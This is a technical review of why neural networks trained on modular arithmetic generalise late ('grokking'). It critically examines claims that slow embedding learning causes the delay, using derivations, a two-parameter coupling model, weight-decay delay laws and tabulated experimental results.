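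Multiplication was the task the network could not solve. Its equivalence with addition does not help, because the answers also have fixed positions on the circle, in their usual order. A trainable table can put the inputs in order of exponent, but it cannot rearrange the answers. Networks that give each answer its own score, like the one in the comparison by AlquBoj and colleagues, do not have this problem.

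### Freezing the embedding

Another way to test the embedding's role is to freeze it at its random starting values. If the network still generalises late, the delay must come from the other weights. Freezing an embedding taken from another trained network is a different experiment, because that embedding already has structure.

The published results conflict. AlquBoj and colleagues reported that freezing the embedding made their network converge slowly, but gave no figures. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, reported that freezing the embedding suppressed grokking in a network with 256 hidden units trained on addition modulo 53. In their normal runs, regular bands appeared in a plot of the similarity between each pair of embeddings before validation accuracy rose. With a frozen embedding, the bands could not form. Salah and Yevick do not give the embedding's dimension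 or the length of training for this test, so it is unclear whether the network was unable to generalise or only needed more time.

Furuta and colleagues got the opposite result. Their one-layer transformer grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 97 with a frozen, random 128-dimensional embedding. The transformer's readout developed waves similar to those in a normal network.

The number of dimensions could account for much of the disagreement. Let F be the table of values that the hidden layer needs to receive, with one row for each token. The network can produce these values if it finds a matrix W for which

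EW = F

If the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, its random rows will almost certainly be linearly independent, so a suitable W exists for any F. W can then build the circles that a trainable embedding would have learned. With fewer dimensions, W can only combine a limited set of random patterns, which on average capture a share *d*/*p* of a given wave's squared size. For 32 dimensions and 97 numbers, that share is about a third.

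The transformer had 128 dimensions for about 100 tokens, so its later weights could compensate. The same is true of the network AlquBoj and colleagues describe, which had 128 dimensions for 99 tokens. Its W could have produced any table that a trainable embedding could, although they attributed its slow convergence to limited flexibility.

Uneven learning speeds are a more likely cause. Under gradient descent, one step on W changes the hidden layer's inputs by −ηEEᵀG, where G is the gradient with respect to those inputs. With one-hot inputs, EEᵀ is the identity matrix, so every pattern across the tokens forms at the same rate. With about 100 random vectors in 128 dimensions, random-matrix theory predicts that the fastest pattern forms over 200 times as quickly as the slowest. The slow patterns also require large values in W, which weight decay penalises. This analysis applies only roughly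 to the network here, because Adam rescales the steps.

The transformer result shows that grokking can occur when the embedding stays fixed during training, so slow updates to the embedding cannot have caused the delay in that case. But the later weights may have had to learn an equivalent embedding, and that may have been slow.

### Grokking on one-hot inputs

A network does not need a separate embedding layer to grok. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to do addition modulo 31 on pairs of one-hot vectors. Their standard network grokked, which they defined as validation accuracy first passing 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reached 100%. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) reports grokking in an even simpler network, with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. Kam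 and colleagues measured delays of 3,700 to 7,500 steps when a ReLU network with one-hot inputs learned multiplication and three tasks that involve squares.

The first weight matrix in these networks still acts as an embedding, so the results do not rule out slow learning of the embedding as a cause of the delay. They show that the delay can occur without a second trainable matrix directly after the embedding.

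Kam and colleagues also added an embedding matrix, by placing a linear layer between the one-hot inputs and the hidden layer. This layer gives each number a vector whose length is the layer's width. They trained three networks at each width on modular addition, for up to 50,000 steps.

| Width of the added layer | Outcome | Median delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Does not fit the training data | – |
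| 4 or 8 | Fits but does not generalise | – |
| 16 | Generalises late | 15,000 |
| 32 | Generalises late | 7,250 |
| 64 | Generalises late | 5,500 |
| 128 | Generalises late | 5,250 |

The delay therefore depends on the embedding's size as well as its presence. Most of the reduction came between 16 and 32 dimensions, and widths of 64 and 128 gave almost the same result. Without the added layer, the one-hot network usually generalised sooner on simple tasks such as addition than on the four harder ones. The extra layer may therefore have lengthened the delay on addition, as AlquBoj and colleagues would predict. But the runs without the layer stopped after 8,000 steps, so any that would have generalised later did not count as successes.

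## Do embeddings lag because each token is updated only when it appears?

AlquBoj and colleagues' first explanation for why the embedding learns slowly is that each row gets a gradient only when its token is in the batch. A number that is often absent should then take longer to reach a useful position, while weight decay keeps shrinking its row. Absences can slow a row's learning, but at the batch sizes the group used, they are too short to explain a long delay. Networks also grok when every training step includes every example, so no number is ever absent.

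### The expected movement of one row

Let *e* be the row for one token and *p* the chance that the token is in a batch. (Here *p* is a probability, not the modulus.) Weight decay changes the row by −ηλ*e* at every step. The data add −η∇L, but only when the token is present. If ∇L is the average gradient at those steps, the expected change per step is

−ηλ*e* − η*p*∇L

AlquBoj and colleagues solved this for a gradient that settles at a constant value *g*. The row stops moving when the decay and the data cancel out, which happens at

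*e* = −*pg*/λ

At each step, the distance from this point shrinks by a fraction ηλ, so it falls to about 37% of its starting value after 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, this takes 1,000 steps for any token. Rarer tokens settle closer to zero, but they don't take longer to settle.

The group's own solution has an extra η in the equilibrium, −η*pg*/λ. This is a slip, because η multiplies both the decay and the gradient and so cancels out. They also concluded that stronger gradients speed up convergence, but their formula for the minimum time does not support this:

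(1/λ) ln(C/ε)

Here C depends on how far the row starts from its equilibrium, ε is the distance that counts as converged, and one unit of time is 1/η steps. The gradient affects the result only through C. For a row that starts near zero, a stronger gradient moves the equilibrium further away, so the row takes slightly longer to converge.

A constant gradient is unrealistic, because the data normally pull less strongly as a row approaches a good position. Suppose instead that the gradient is *h*(*e* − *e*\*), where *e*\* is the position that best fits the data and *h* is the strength of the pull. The row then approaches

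*phe*\*/(λ + *ph*)

at a rate of λ + *ph*, which means that the remaining distance falls to 37% after 1/(η(λ + *ph*)) steps. With *h* = 1, λ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, frequency makes a large difference:

| Chance of being in a batch | Rate | Steps to cut the distance to 37% | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1,960 | 98% of *e*\* |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 50,000 | 50% of *e*\* |

In this version a rare token's embedding moves slowly, and weight decay also keeps it well short of its best position. The model is still much simpler than a network. It treats a row's best position, *e*\*, as fixed, although in a network that position changes as W and the other rows change. It also learns only one thing, so it cannot produce a gap between fitting the training data and generalising.

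### How often a number is absent

Modular arithmetic, unlike language, has no tokens as rare as the second one in the table. *TIDE* (2026) reports that rare tokens in language get about a millionth of the gradient signal that common ones get. In modular arithmetic with 97 equally common numbers, a random operand differs from a given number with probability 96/97. A batch of B equations has 2B operands, so the number is absent from the batch with probability (96/97)²ᴮ.

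| Batch size | Chance that a given number is absent | Average count of absent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 27% | 26 |
| 128 | 7% | 7 |
| 512 | 0.002% | 0.002 |

With batches of 64, *p* is therefore about 0.73. If the gradient were equally strong each time the token appeared, the row would need at most 36% more steps than if the token were in every batch. Manir and Rupa's standard run took 33 times as long to generalise as to fit its training data.

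For plain gradient descent, even 36% is too high. Each number occurs in about 2% of the equations. With a batch of one equation, a number is absent 98% of the time but gets the equation's whole gradient when it is present. With the full training set as the batch, it gets a gradient at every step, but the equations that contain it make up only 2% of the average. Small batches make the movement less regular, but at the same weights the expected movement per step is the same in both cases, because it depends on the token's share of the training equations and not on the batch size.

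AlquBoj and colleagues used *p* in both senses. In their update rule, it is the chance that a token is in the batch. But when they looked for the best sampling probabilities, they required the values of *p* to add up to 1, which is true of shares but not of these chances (for 97 numbers and batches of 64, the chances add up to about 71). They recommended equal probabilities when all tokens have gradients of the same size, but in that case every choice of probabilities gives the same predicted reduction in the loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer equal ones.

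### What Adam does with an absent token

The group trained in PyTorch with ordinary Adam, whose momentum keeps changing a token's embedding row even when the batch doesn't contain that token. PyTorch's documentation also describes an alternative, SparseAdam, which updates only the entries with non-zero gradients.

At the usual setting, the running average of the gradient loses 10% of its value per step, so it takes about seven steps to halve. In batches of 64, a given number is missing from seven batches in a row only about 0.01% of the time. Momentum therefore keeps updating the row during almost every absence.

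Adam's division by √*v* also partly compensates for rarity. If the gradient is *g* whenever the token is present, the average gradient *m* is about *pg* and the average squared gradient *v* is about *pg*². The typical step is then

η × *pg*/√(*pg*²) = η√*p*

A token with *p* = 0.01 moves at a tenth of full speed instead of a hundredth. A number with *p* = 0.73 moves at about 86% of full speed. This estimate leaves out random variation in the gradient from batch to batch, but that variation also affects the downstream weights.

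The effect of weight decay on an absent token's embedding depends on the version of Adam. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017), which introduced AdamW, pointed out that the older version adds the decay term λ*e* to the gradient before Adam rescales it, whereas AdamW shrinks every weight at the same rate.

The difference becomes extreme if a token is absent for a very long time. In the older version, λ*e* is eventually the only gradient left, and Adam rescales it so that each entry of the row shrinks by about η per step, however small λ is. With η = 0.001, an entry of 0.1 would reach zero in roughly 100 steps. Under AdamW with λ = 0.001, the same entry would take about 700,000 steps to halve.

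AlquBoj and colleagues used Adam with λ = 0.001, probably in the older form, since that is PyTorch's default. But *v* takes about 700 steps to halve at the usual setting, so a token's absence for a few steps does not trigger this rapid shrinking.

Small gradients can have a similar effect even when every token is present. Sager and colleagues trained on full batches with the older form of decay. When their network first fit the training data, the outgoing weights of the neurons in its first hidden layer were similar in overall size. During the delay, the outgoing weights of neurons with small gradients shrank to a fraction of that size, and about 84 of the 256 neurons ended up nearly unused. When they scaled each neuron's decay to match its gradient, almost all stayed in use. They measured hidden neurons, not embedding rows, but the result means that uneven shrinking during the delay doesn't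 by itself show that tokens were absent.

### Changing the training split

AlquBoj and colleagues tested whether token frequency matters by changing which equations went into the training set. They reserved 20% of all pairs for validation and drew the training set, equal to 30% of all pairs, from the rest. A uniform split spread the combinations of the two numbers evenly between training and validation. A skewed split included some values of the first number more often than others, and a random split imposed neither pattern. They trained the same network on each split, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batch sizes of 64, 128 and 512.

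With small batches, networks usually generalised sooner on the uniform split than on the random one. The difference was much smaller with batches of 512. On the skewed split, networks fit the training data but levelled off at a lower validation accuracy. These results appear as curves, without delays in steps or any mention of repeated runs, so a modest difference between two curves could come from the random starting weights.

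The best support for their explanation is that the gap between the uniform and random splits shrinks with larger batches. Larger batches should help if the problem is that some numbers are too often absent from a batch. Batch size does not change the information in a training set, so larger batches should not have helped if the random split were worse only because it contained less information.

However, a random split does not make any number very rare. In a training set of 2,823 pairs, each number fills about 58 operand positions on average, and a less common one might fill 45. That number would be absent from 36% of batches of 64, compared with 27% for an average number. By the √*p* estimate, its embedding row would move only about 7% more slowly.

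Changing the batch size also affects the rest of the network, including the readout. Each equation has two operands but only one answer, so a given answer is absent from about half of all batches of 64. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) analysed a simple model that takes no input and learns how often each token occurs. With RMSProp, which rescales gradients much as Adam does, the model settled on too low a probability for any token that was regularly absent for at least two batches in a row. Large batches could therefore help partly by reducing this distortion in the readout.

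The order of the batches can also matter. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic with a modulus of 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible pairs. Validation accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs when the examples were reshuffled every epoch, but it reached 99.5% within 659 epochs when one random order was repeated. Each example appeared equally often in both runs, so the number of updates per token cannot explain the difference.

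Another problem with the skewed split is that it gives the network little information about where to place numbers that appear in few training equations relative to the others. If 20 of the 97 numbers never appeared in training, the network would have learned about both operands in only 63% of all pairs, and more training would not fill the gap. Slow updates would be more likely to cause a late rise in accuracy than a permanent plateau, unless weight decay held the embeddings of rare numbers far from their best positions.

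AlquBoj and colleagues attributed the plateau to imbalanced token probabilities. But they also reported that skewed splits still held back generalisation on multiplication when they tried higher learning rates and batches of up to 1,024. Even a number with only ten operand positions in the training set would appear in 97% of batches of 1,024. The result therefore fits a lack of information in the training set better than a lack of embedding updates.

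Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking Explained*, found a similar plateau on data without tokens. Each example was a list of 117 numbers belonging to one of four classes, each with two subclasses. The network's accuracy stayed low when they removed a subclass from the training set, but the network generalised late if they kept a small fraction of that subclass's examples. In a second dataset, the subclasses within a class resembled one another, and networks generalised late even with whole subclasses missing. Generalisation depended on whether the remaining examples contained enough information about the missing ones.

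This does not rule out an effect of slow updates on skewed splits. Training on a skewed split with full batches would help separate that effect from the effect of missing equations, because every number in the training set would get a gradient at every step, but the same equations would still be missing.

### Grokking with every number in every batch

Several studies have used full batches on ordinary random splits, and their networks grokked. Manir and Rupa used full batches in their standard run and with a transformer, which had a mean delay of 50,800 steps over five runs. Hampton and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on full batches, and all 25 runs passed 95% validation accuracy, after 18,368 steps on average. Sager and colleagues and Yildirim also used full batches. Grokking therefore does not require tokens to be missing from some batches, though missing tokens might lengthen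 the delay when batches are small.

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) removed both parts of the proposed mechanism. It studied addition modulo 97 in a two-layer transformer, with the whole training set in each batch and no weight decay, so every number received a gradient at every step and no decay shrank its embedding row.

In networks trained with weight decay, the strength of the decay predicts the delay before generalisation much better than token coverage does. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition and multiplication together, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and batches of 512. The table compares 1/(ηλ), the time constant from the first calculation above, with the mean number of steps before accuracy on unseen addition problems reached 90%.

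| Weight decay λ | 1/(ηλ) in steps | Steps to 90% accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 3,333 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 5,000 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 97,967 | 9.8 |

The delay before generalisation grew more than sevenfold while the batch size stayed the same. Except at the strongest weight decay, it was eight to ten times 1/(ηλ). Without weight decay, the networks never generalised. AdamW applies weight decay equally to every weight, so this pattern does not show that the embedding is slower than the other layers.

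The wait also depends on how far the weights have to shrink. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) found that the delay rose in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of the weights' size after memorising to their size after generalising. With the same transformer, learning rate and weight decay, the delay was 960 steps for addition modulo 97 and 3,320 for multiplication modulo 97. The paper attributes the difference to a larger ratio in multiplication. Token frequency does not explain the difference, because the numbers occur equally often in both tasks.

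Token frequency can still affect training with full batches, even when no token is absent. Under plain gradient descent, an embedding row's gradient can stay small throughout training because few equations contribute to it, though Adam largely offsets this difference in gradient size. AlquBoj and colleagues included update frequency in their formula for the embedding's learning rate.

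## How does multiplying embeddings by the next weight matrix tie their learning together?

AlquBoj and colleagues also give a reason for the embedding's slowness that does not depend on absent tokens. The network multiplies the embedding matrix E by the next weight matrix W, so the gradient of each matrix contains the other, which they call bilinear coupling. If E starts much larger than W, training mostly changes W, and E can stay near its random starting values after the network has fit its training data. Weight decay then slowly evens out their sizes, on a timescale similar to that of grokking. This does not change the network's answers, so it cannot produce generalisation by itself.

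### A model with two numbers

Suppose that the embedding is a single number *e*, the next weight is a single number *w*, and the model outputs their product. If the right output is 1, the squared-error loss and its gradients are

L = ½(*ew* − 1)²

∂L/∂*e* = (*ew* − 1)*w*

∂L/∂*w* = (*ew* − 1)*e*

With *e* = 2 and *w* = 0.1, the gradients are −0.08 for *e* and −1.6 for *w*. The first step of gradient descent therefore moves *w* 20 times as far as *e*.

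Both gradients are zero when *e* and *w* are zero, even though the output is wrong. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if *e* and *w* move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move away with opposite signs. Learning is slow nearby because the gradients are small. With a learning rate of 0.001, the product takes about 6,900 steps to reach 0.99 if both numbers start at 0.01, but about 1,000 steps if they start at *e* = 2 and *w* = 0.1.

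AlquBoj and colleagues argue that saddle points of this kind contribute to grokking. In the two-number model, however, the training loss stays high near the saddle, so the saddle delays fitting the training data. The delay in generalisation starts after fitting. A saddle could lengthen that delay only in a larger network, if one part of EW memorised the data while a more useful part was still growing from near zero.

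For very small steps, the path follows gradient flow, in which *e*² and *w*² change at the same rate:

d(*e*²)/d*t* = d(*w*²)/d*t* = 2*ew*(1 − *ew*)

One unit of *t* is 1/η steps. The difference *e*² − *w*² stays constant during training. In the example it starts at 3.99, so the model has to stop where *ew* = 1 and the difference is still 3.99, near *e* = 2.06 and *w* = 0.49. By then the weight has grown almost fivefold and the embedding by only 3%.

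If the embedding has *c* times the learning rate of *w*, the conserved quantity becomes *e*² − *cw*². With *c* = 10, the model ends near *e* = 2.38 and *w* = 0.42, so the embedding grows by 19%. The model also fits sooner, because the error 1 − *ew* shrinks at a rate of *e*² + *cw*². The product *ew* reaches 0.99 in about 700 steps instead of 1,000.

The gain in speed would be much larger if the embedding were smaller than the weight. Starting from *e* = 0.1 and *w* = 2, setting *c* to 10 raises the initial rate from about 4 to 40, but hardly affects where the model ends up. When the embedding is large, raising its learning rate mainly increases its share of the change in the product.

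### What weight decay adds

Weight decay adds −λ*e* to the rate of change of *e* and −λ*w* to that of *w*. The difference between the squares then shrinks:

d(*e*² − *w*²)/d*t* = −2λ(*e*² − *w*²)

It decays as exp(−2λ*t*), falling to about 37% of its initial size after 1/(2ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, that takes 50,000 steps.

| Steps | *e* | *w* | *ew* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
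| 2,000 | 2.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | 1.40 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 200,000 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The output is almost the same after 2,000 steps as after 200,000, although the quick fit followed by a long, slow change in the weights resembles grokking. Making *e* and *w* more equal cannot turn a wrong answer into a right one. It could affect generalisation only indirectly, because their sizes determine how strongly each responds to later gradients.

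Raising the embedding's learning rate also speeds up this slow phase, because the learning rate multiplies both the decay term and the gradient. With *c* = 10, a dominant embedding shrinks up to ten times as fast. Once *e* and *w* are nearly equal, the remaining difference closes about 1.8 times as fast. Experimenters who raise only the embedding's learning rate therefore also increase its weight decay per step, unless they divide the embedding's λ by the same factor.

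### The matrix version

The same calculation works for matrices. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product EW, then the gradient of E is GWᵀ and the gradient of W is EᵀG. Under gradient flow, these two gradients keep

EᵀE − WWᵀ

constant, and weight decay shrinks every entry of it as exp(−2λ*t*). The diagonal entries have a simple meaning. For each of the *d* coordinates of the embedding, the sum of squares in that column of E minus the sum of squares in the matching row of W stays the same.

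In the network that AlquBoj and colleagues trained, W contains a separate block of rows, Wᵢ, for each of the four input positions. The law still holds if WWᵀ is replaced with the sum of WᵢWᵢᵀ over the four blocks.

The law requires E to affect the loss only through its product with W, with no nonlinearity or normalisation in between. The layers after W can take any form. E and W must also have the same learning rate and weight decay, and the law applies to small steps of plain gradient descent. It does not hold under Adam, which rescales each gradient entry separately, or in a typical transformer, where skip connections carry the embedding past the next matrices without multiplying it.

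Coupling also changes which solutions weight decay favours, which could affect generalisation. For a fixed product *u* = *ew*, the smallest value of *e*² + *w*² is 2|*u*|, which occurs when *e* and *w* have equal magnitude. Once they are balanced, decay therefore penalises the size of the product. For matrices, the penalty is on the sum of the singular values of EW, the amounts by which the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. This favours low-rank products, which use few directions. A table made from five circles needs only ten directions, while a random one for 97 numbers can need 97, so the penalty could help training reach the circular solution.

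A one-hot network with no separate embedding layer, whose first weight matrix leads straight into a nonlinearity, does not have this penalty on that matrix. Weight decay instead penalises the sum of the matrix's squared singular values, which does much less to remove small ones. AlquBoj and colleagues found that the rank of EW fell during training whether they used ordinary Adam, stronger weight decay or a higher learning rate for the embedding. They concluded that rank alone does not explain when generalisation begins.

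### The proposed learning-rate ratio

AlquBoj and colleagues used the coupling to derive a learning rate for the embedding. Their Proposition 4.1 says that E and W will receive updates of similar size if

*c* ∝ (σ(E)/σ(W)) × (f_W/f_E)

where σ is a matrix's largest singular value and f is how often the matrix receives an update. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The gradient of E is GWᵀ, so its size is roughly proportional to σ(W). Likewise, the gradient of W is roughly proportional to σ(E).
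2. Multiplying by the learning rates and frequencies gives a ratio of update sizes equal to η_Eσ(W)f_E / (η_Wσ(E)f_W), up to a constant.
3. Holding this ratio fixed and solving for *c* = η_E/η_W gives the formula.

Step 1 is an approximation because the largest singular value sets only an upper limit on each gradient's size. The gradient reaches that limit only if G lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most.

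In the two-number model, the formula gives *c* = 2/0.1 = 20 if the constant is 1, which makes the first steps of *e* and *w* equal. But *w* soon grows, so if *c* stays at 20, the model ends near *e* = 2.60 and *w* = 0.38, and the embedding has moved about twice as far as the weight. Keeping the movements equal would require lowering *c* during training. AlquBoj and colleagues kept *c* fixed at 10, which they chose from the singular values they observed and from tests of different ratios.

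Each number appears in almost every batch of 512, so f_W/f_E is close to 1 and most of the proposed correction must come from the singular values.

The proposition balances the sizes of updates but does not derive a time to generalise, and its derivation includes neither validation accuracy nor the time needed to fit the training data. Equal updates can also produce unequal relative changes. In the example, a change of 0.1 doubles *w* but increases *e* by only 5%. Equal percentage changes would need *c* = 400, the square of the ratio of *e* to *w*.

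### Starting sizes under Adam

The argument about gradient size does not apply well to the group's own networks, because Adam would move *e* and *w* by about the same amount at each step. Starting from *e* = 2 and *w* = 0.1, the model would end near *e* = 2.33 and *w* = 0.43, close to the result of plain gradient descent with *c* = 10. In this example, Adam already makes most of the correction that the higher learning rate is meant to provide.

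However, equal steps still change a large weight by a smaller percentage than a small one, so the starting sizes matter. PyTorch draws the weights of an ordinary linear layer evenly from −1/√n to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. Embeddings start from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, according to *nn_embedding function*, a documentation page for the R version of the library. For the network that AlquBoj and colleagues describe, with 99 tokens, 128-dimensional embeddings and 512 hidden units, these defaults imply the following:

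| | Embedding E | Next matrix W |
|---|---|---|
| Size of matrix | 99 × 128 | 512 × 512 |
| Standard deviation of entries | 1 | 0.026 |
| Largest singular value, approximately | 21 | 1.2 |
| Adam step of 0.001, relative to a typical entry | 0.1% | 3.9% |

At first, Adam can therefore change W about 39 times as fast as E, relative to the size of each. Setting *c* to 10 reduces this ratio to about four. This supports the claim that the embedding learns slowly, but suggests that the cause is the starting sizes of the weights rather than the size of the gradients.

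AlquBoj and colleagues state that PyTorch scales its starting weights by √(2/*d*), and that this makes σ(E) much larger than σ(W) because W has more dimensions. Under that rule, the two singular values would be almost equal, at about 2.7 and 2.8, if *d* is 128 for E and 512 for W. They are still right that σ(E) is much larger, because PyTorch's actual defaults start embeddings at a much larger scale than other layers.

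The group also reported that starting with small embeddings improved convergence, but gave no figures. They attributed this to stronger early gradients. That explanation does not follow from the coupling, because a smaller E weakens the gradient of W and does not directly strengthen the gradient of E. Under Adam, relative step size is a better explanation. If a typical embedding entry starts at 0.1 instead of 1, a step of 0.001 changes it by 1% instead of 0.1%.

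Making the embeddings smaller also makes the weights much smaller overall. With the defaults above, the embedding accounts for about 98% of the sum of all squared weights at the start of training. Shrinking its entries to a tenth of their size would remove about 97% of that sum. The test therefore cannot distinguish the coupling explanation from theories in which the delay depends on overall weight size.

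### Delay laws based on the size of the weights

Several theories predict the delay from weight decay and overall weight size, without treating the embedding differently from other layers. Like *Omnigrok*, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* treats the delay as the time that decay takes to shrink the weights. If V is the sum of all squared weights and shrinks by a fraction γ per step, the delay is roughly

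(1/γ) ln(V_mem/V_post)

where V_mem is the value when the network fits its training data and V_post is the value after it generalises. In ten runs of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, with thresholds of 99% for both accuracies, the formula gave a mean delay of 1,251 steps. The measured mean was 1,000. The paper also proposes a way to predict the delay shortly after the network fits its data. Over 60 runs, those predictions were off by 35% on average, and 57 of them were too long.

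The measured γ was about 0.0014, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The weights shrank more slowly than they would have under decay alone, which reduces every weight by 0.1% and so its square by about 0.2%. Gradients that preserve the fit to the training data probably account for the difference. The paper instead compares γ with ηλ = 0.001 and concludes that AdamW speeds up the shrinking.

The formula predicted the delay less well when the learning rate changed. Reducing η from 0.002 to 0.0001, a factor of 20, increased the mean time to generalise from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of roughly 120. The ratio of weight sizes could also have changed, but it affects the delay only through its logarithm.

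The embedding may have accounted for most of this transformer's overall weight size, V. With very weak decay, V was about 14,800 when the network fit its training data. An embedding of 97 numbers in 128 dimensions, initialised with PyTorch's defaults, would contribute about 12,400 of that. If the paper used those defaults, much of the shrinking its law describes took place in the embedding, although the embedding does not appear explicitly in the law.

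*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) examines which part of the shrinking matters for generalisation. Its exact results cover models whose output is linear in their weights. Once such a model has fit its training data, the data constrain weight changes that would alter its training predictions. Only weight decay acts on changes that leave those predictions the same. Many of these changes alter predictions on new examples, but some alter no predictions at all. Decay shrinks both kinds at the same rate, but only shrinking the kind that affects new examples can improve generalisation.

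Multiplying *e* by a number and dividing *w* by it leaves every prediction the same. By Kim's distinction, then, the balance between E and W can change on the same timescale as generalisation without causing generalisation.

For gradient descent with momentum β, Kim derived a waiting time of about

((1 − β)/(ηλ)) × ln(A/ε)

Here A is the size of the unwanted part of the weights that affects new examples, and ε is the size at which it no longer matters. The factor 1 − β appears when the decay term is part of the gradient, because momentum then repeats each decay step with fading strength and multiplies its total effect by 1/(1 − β). If decay is separate from the gradient, the factor disappears and the wait is ten times as long when β = 0.9. Kim did not analyse Adam.

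Kim tested the law on a nonlinear network that learned addition modulo 17 from one-hot inputs, with starting weights five times the standard size. The network fit its training data after about 400 steps and reached 90% validation accuracy after about 10,500. Kim then trained it with 27 combinations of learning rate (η), weight decay (λ) and momentum (β). Among the runs that reached 90% before training ended, the number of steps needed was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ).

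This is good evidence for the predicted scaling, although every run used the same starting weights and training examples. The law does not give the absolute delay, because the logarithm depends on quantities that the law does not supply. The part of the weights that should have controlled the delay also shrank several times more slowly than the validation loss. Kim took this as a sign that the network was still learning new features, which the linear theory does not cover. The theory excludes products such as *ew*, so it cannot show whether coupling lengthens the delay.

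Similar scaling occurs in models without embeddings. In the linear models of Levi and colleagues, weight decay of strength λ sets a timescale proportional to 1/λ for the loss on new data. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* predicts the same dependence, but attributes it to stronger decay making the network leave its initial lazy state sooner. A delay inversely proportional to weight decay is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

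### Holding the weights at a fixed size

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, changed the overall weight size directly. They trained a network with learned 128-dimensional embeddings on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 59, using AdamW and full batches. They first trained networks without constraining the norm of the weights, the square root of V, and measured it when validation accuracy reached 90%. In new runs, they waited until the network had fit its training data, then rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value.

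| Norm, relative to unconstrained networks | Median steps to 90% validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Each median comes from 16 runs, though at the largest norm a few runs did not reach 90% within 30,000 steps. Increasing the norm by about a third, from 0.85 to 1.15, made generalisation take nine times as long. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of only about 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm.

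These results show that the overall size of the weights matters, but they count against the simplest version of the norm-based theory, in which the delay is only the time the weights need to shrink. Networks held at the final size, a relative norm of 1.00, took about as long to generalise as unconstrained ones, so something besides total size has to change during the delay. Weight decay could still contribute, because the rescaling does not stop it from shrinking unneeded patterns relative to useful ones.

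Truong and colleagues also tested individual layers by multiplying the embedding, the hidden weights or the readout by 0.8 once, after the network had fit its training data, and then letting training continue. None of these changes moved the time to generalise by more than about 3%. This is weak evidence against a special role for the embedding's size, because the change was small and training could undo it. They did not hold the size of each layer fixed separately.

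Their networks grokked without a very large starting embedding, so grokking does not require one. They scaled each layer's starting weights by one over the square root of its number of inputs, so embedding entries started near 0.1 instead of 1, and the embedding did not dominate the total as it would with PyTorch's defaults.

Normalisation weakens the link between weight size and the delay. Truong and colleagues trained a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal vectors to a standard size. The scale of the embedding therefore has little direct effect on the output. The transformer's total weight norm at generalisation varied with the amount of training data, and only the readout's norm stayed nearly constant. In a transformer without normalisation, the delay depended on the total norm even more strongly than in their main network.

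Weight decay is not always necessary either. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking, but Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other regularisation. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 parameters grokked addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% with a weight decay strength of λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 1.

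A more direct test of coupling would swap the norms of E and W just after the network fits its training data. For example, if E had a norm of 20 and W had a norm of 5, the experimenter would divide E by four and multiply W by four. With no normalisation between the two matrices, this would change their balance but keep the total norm and every answer the same. If the delay changed, the coupling would have an effect that overall weight size could not explain.

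## Does a higher learning rate for the embeddings bring generalisation forward?

When AlquBoj and colleagues multiplied the embedding's learning rate by ten, their networks generalised sooner on four arithmetic tasks. This is the most direct support for the idea that a slow-learning embedding lengthens the delay before generalisation. However, they did not try the same increase on any other layer, and other researchers have shortened the delay by changing only how the hidden matrices learn.

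### Adam with a faster embedding

Adam-LR is ordinary Adam except that the embedding's learning rate is *c* times that of the other weights. AlquBoj and colleagues compared it with ordinary Adam on their usual network, using a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 and batches of 512. With *c* = 10, the embedding's learning rate was 0.1.

Validation accuracy rose earlier with Adam-LR on all four tasks. The group called the acceleration significant, but gave no step counts and did not mention repeating the runs. A single pair of runs would be weak evidence, but four results in the same direction are somewhat stronger, because if the two methods were equally good, Adam-LR would win on all four tasks one time in 16.

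The group also tried other values of *c*. When *c* was small, the embedding learned too little, and when it was large, training became unstable. They found that *c* = 10 gave the best balance on all four tasks.

These experiments test a fixed ratio, not the group's formula for *c*, whose value would change during training. The formula also contains an unknown constant, so almost any best ratio would be consistent with it. With PyTorch's default starting weights and a constant of 1, *c* would start at about 18.

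The higher learning rate probably helped by making updates larger relative to the embedding's large starting weights. Missing updates cannot explain the improvement, because almost every batch of 512 contains every number.

### Missing controls

AlquBoj and colleagues also tried a frozen embedding, a smaller starting embedding and stronger weight decay, but none of these experiments shows whether a higher learning rate for W or the readout would have worked as well.

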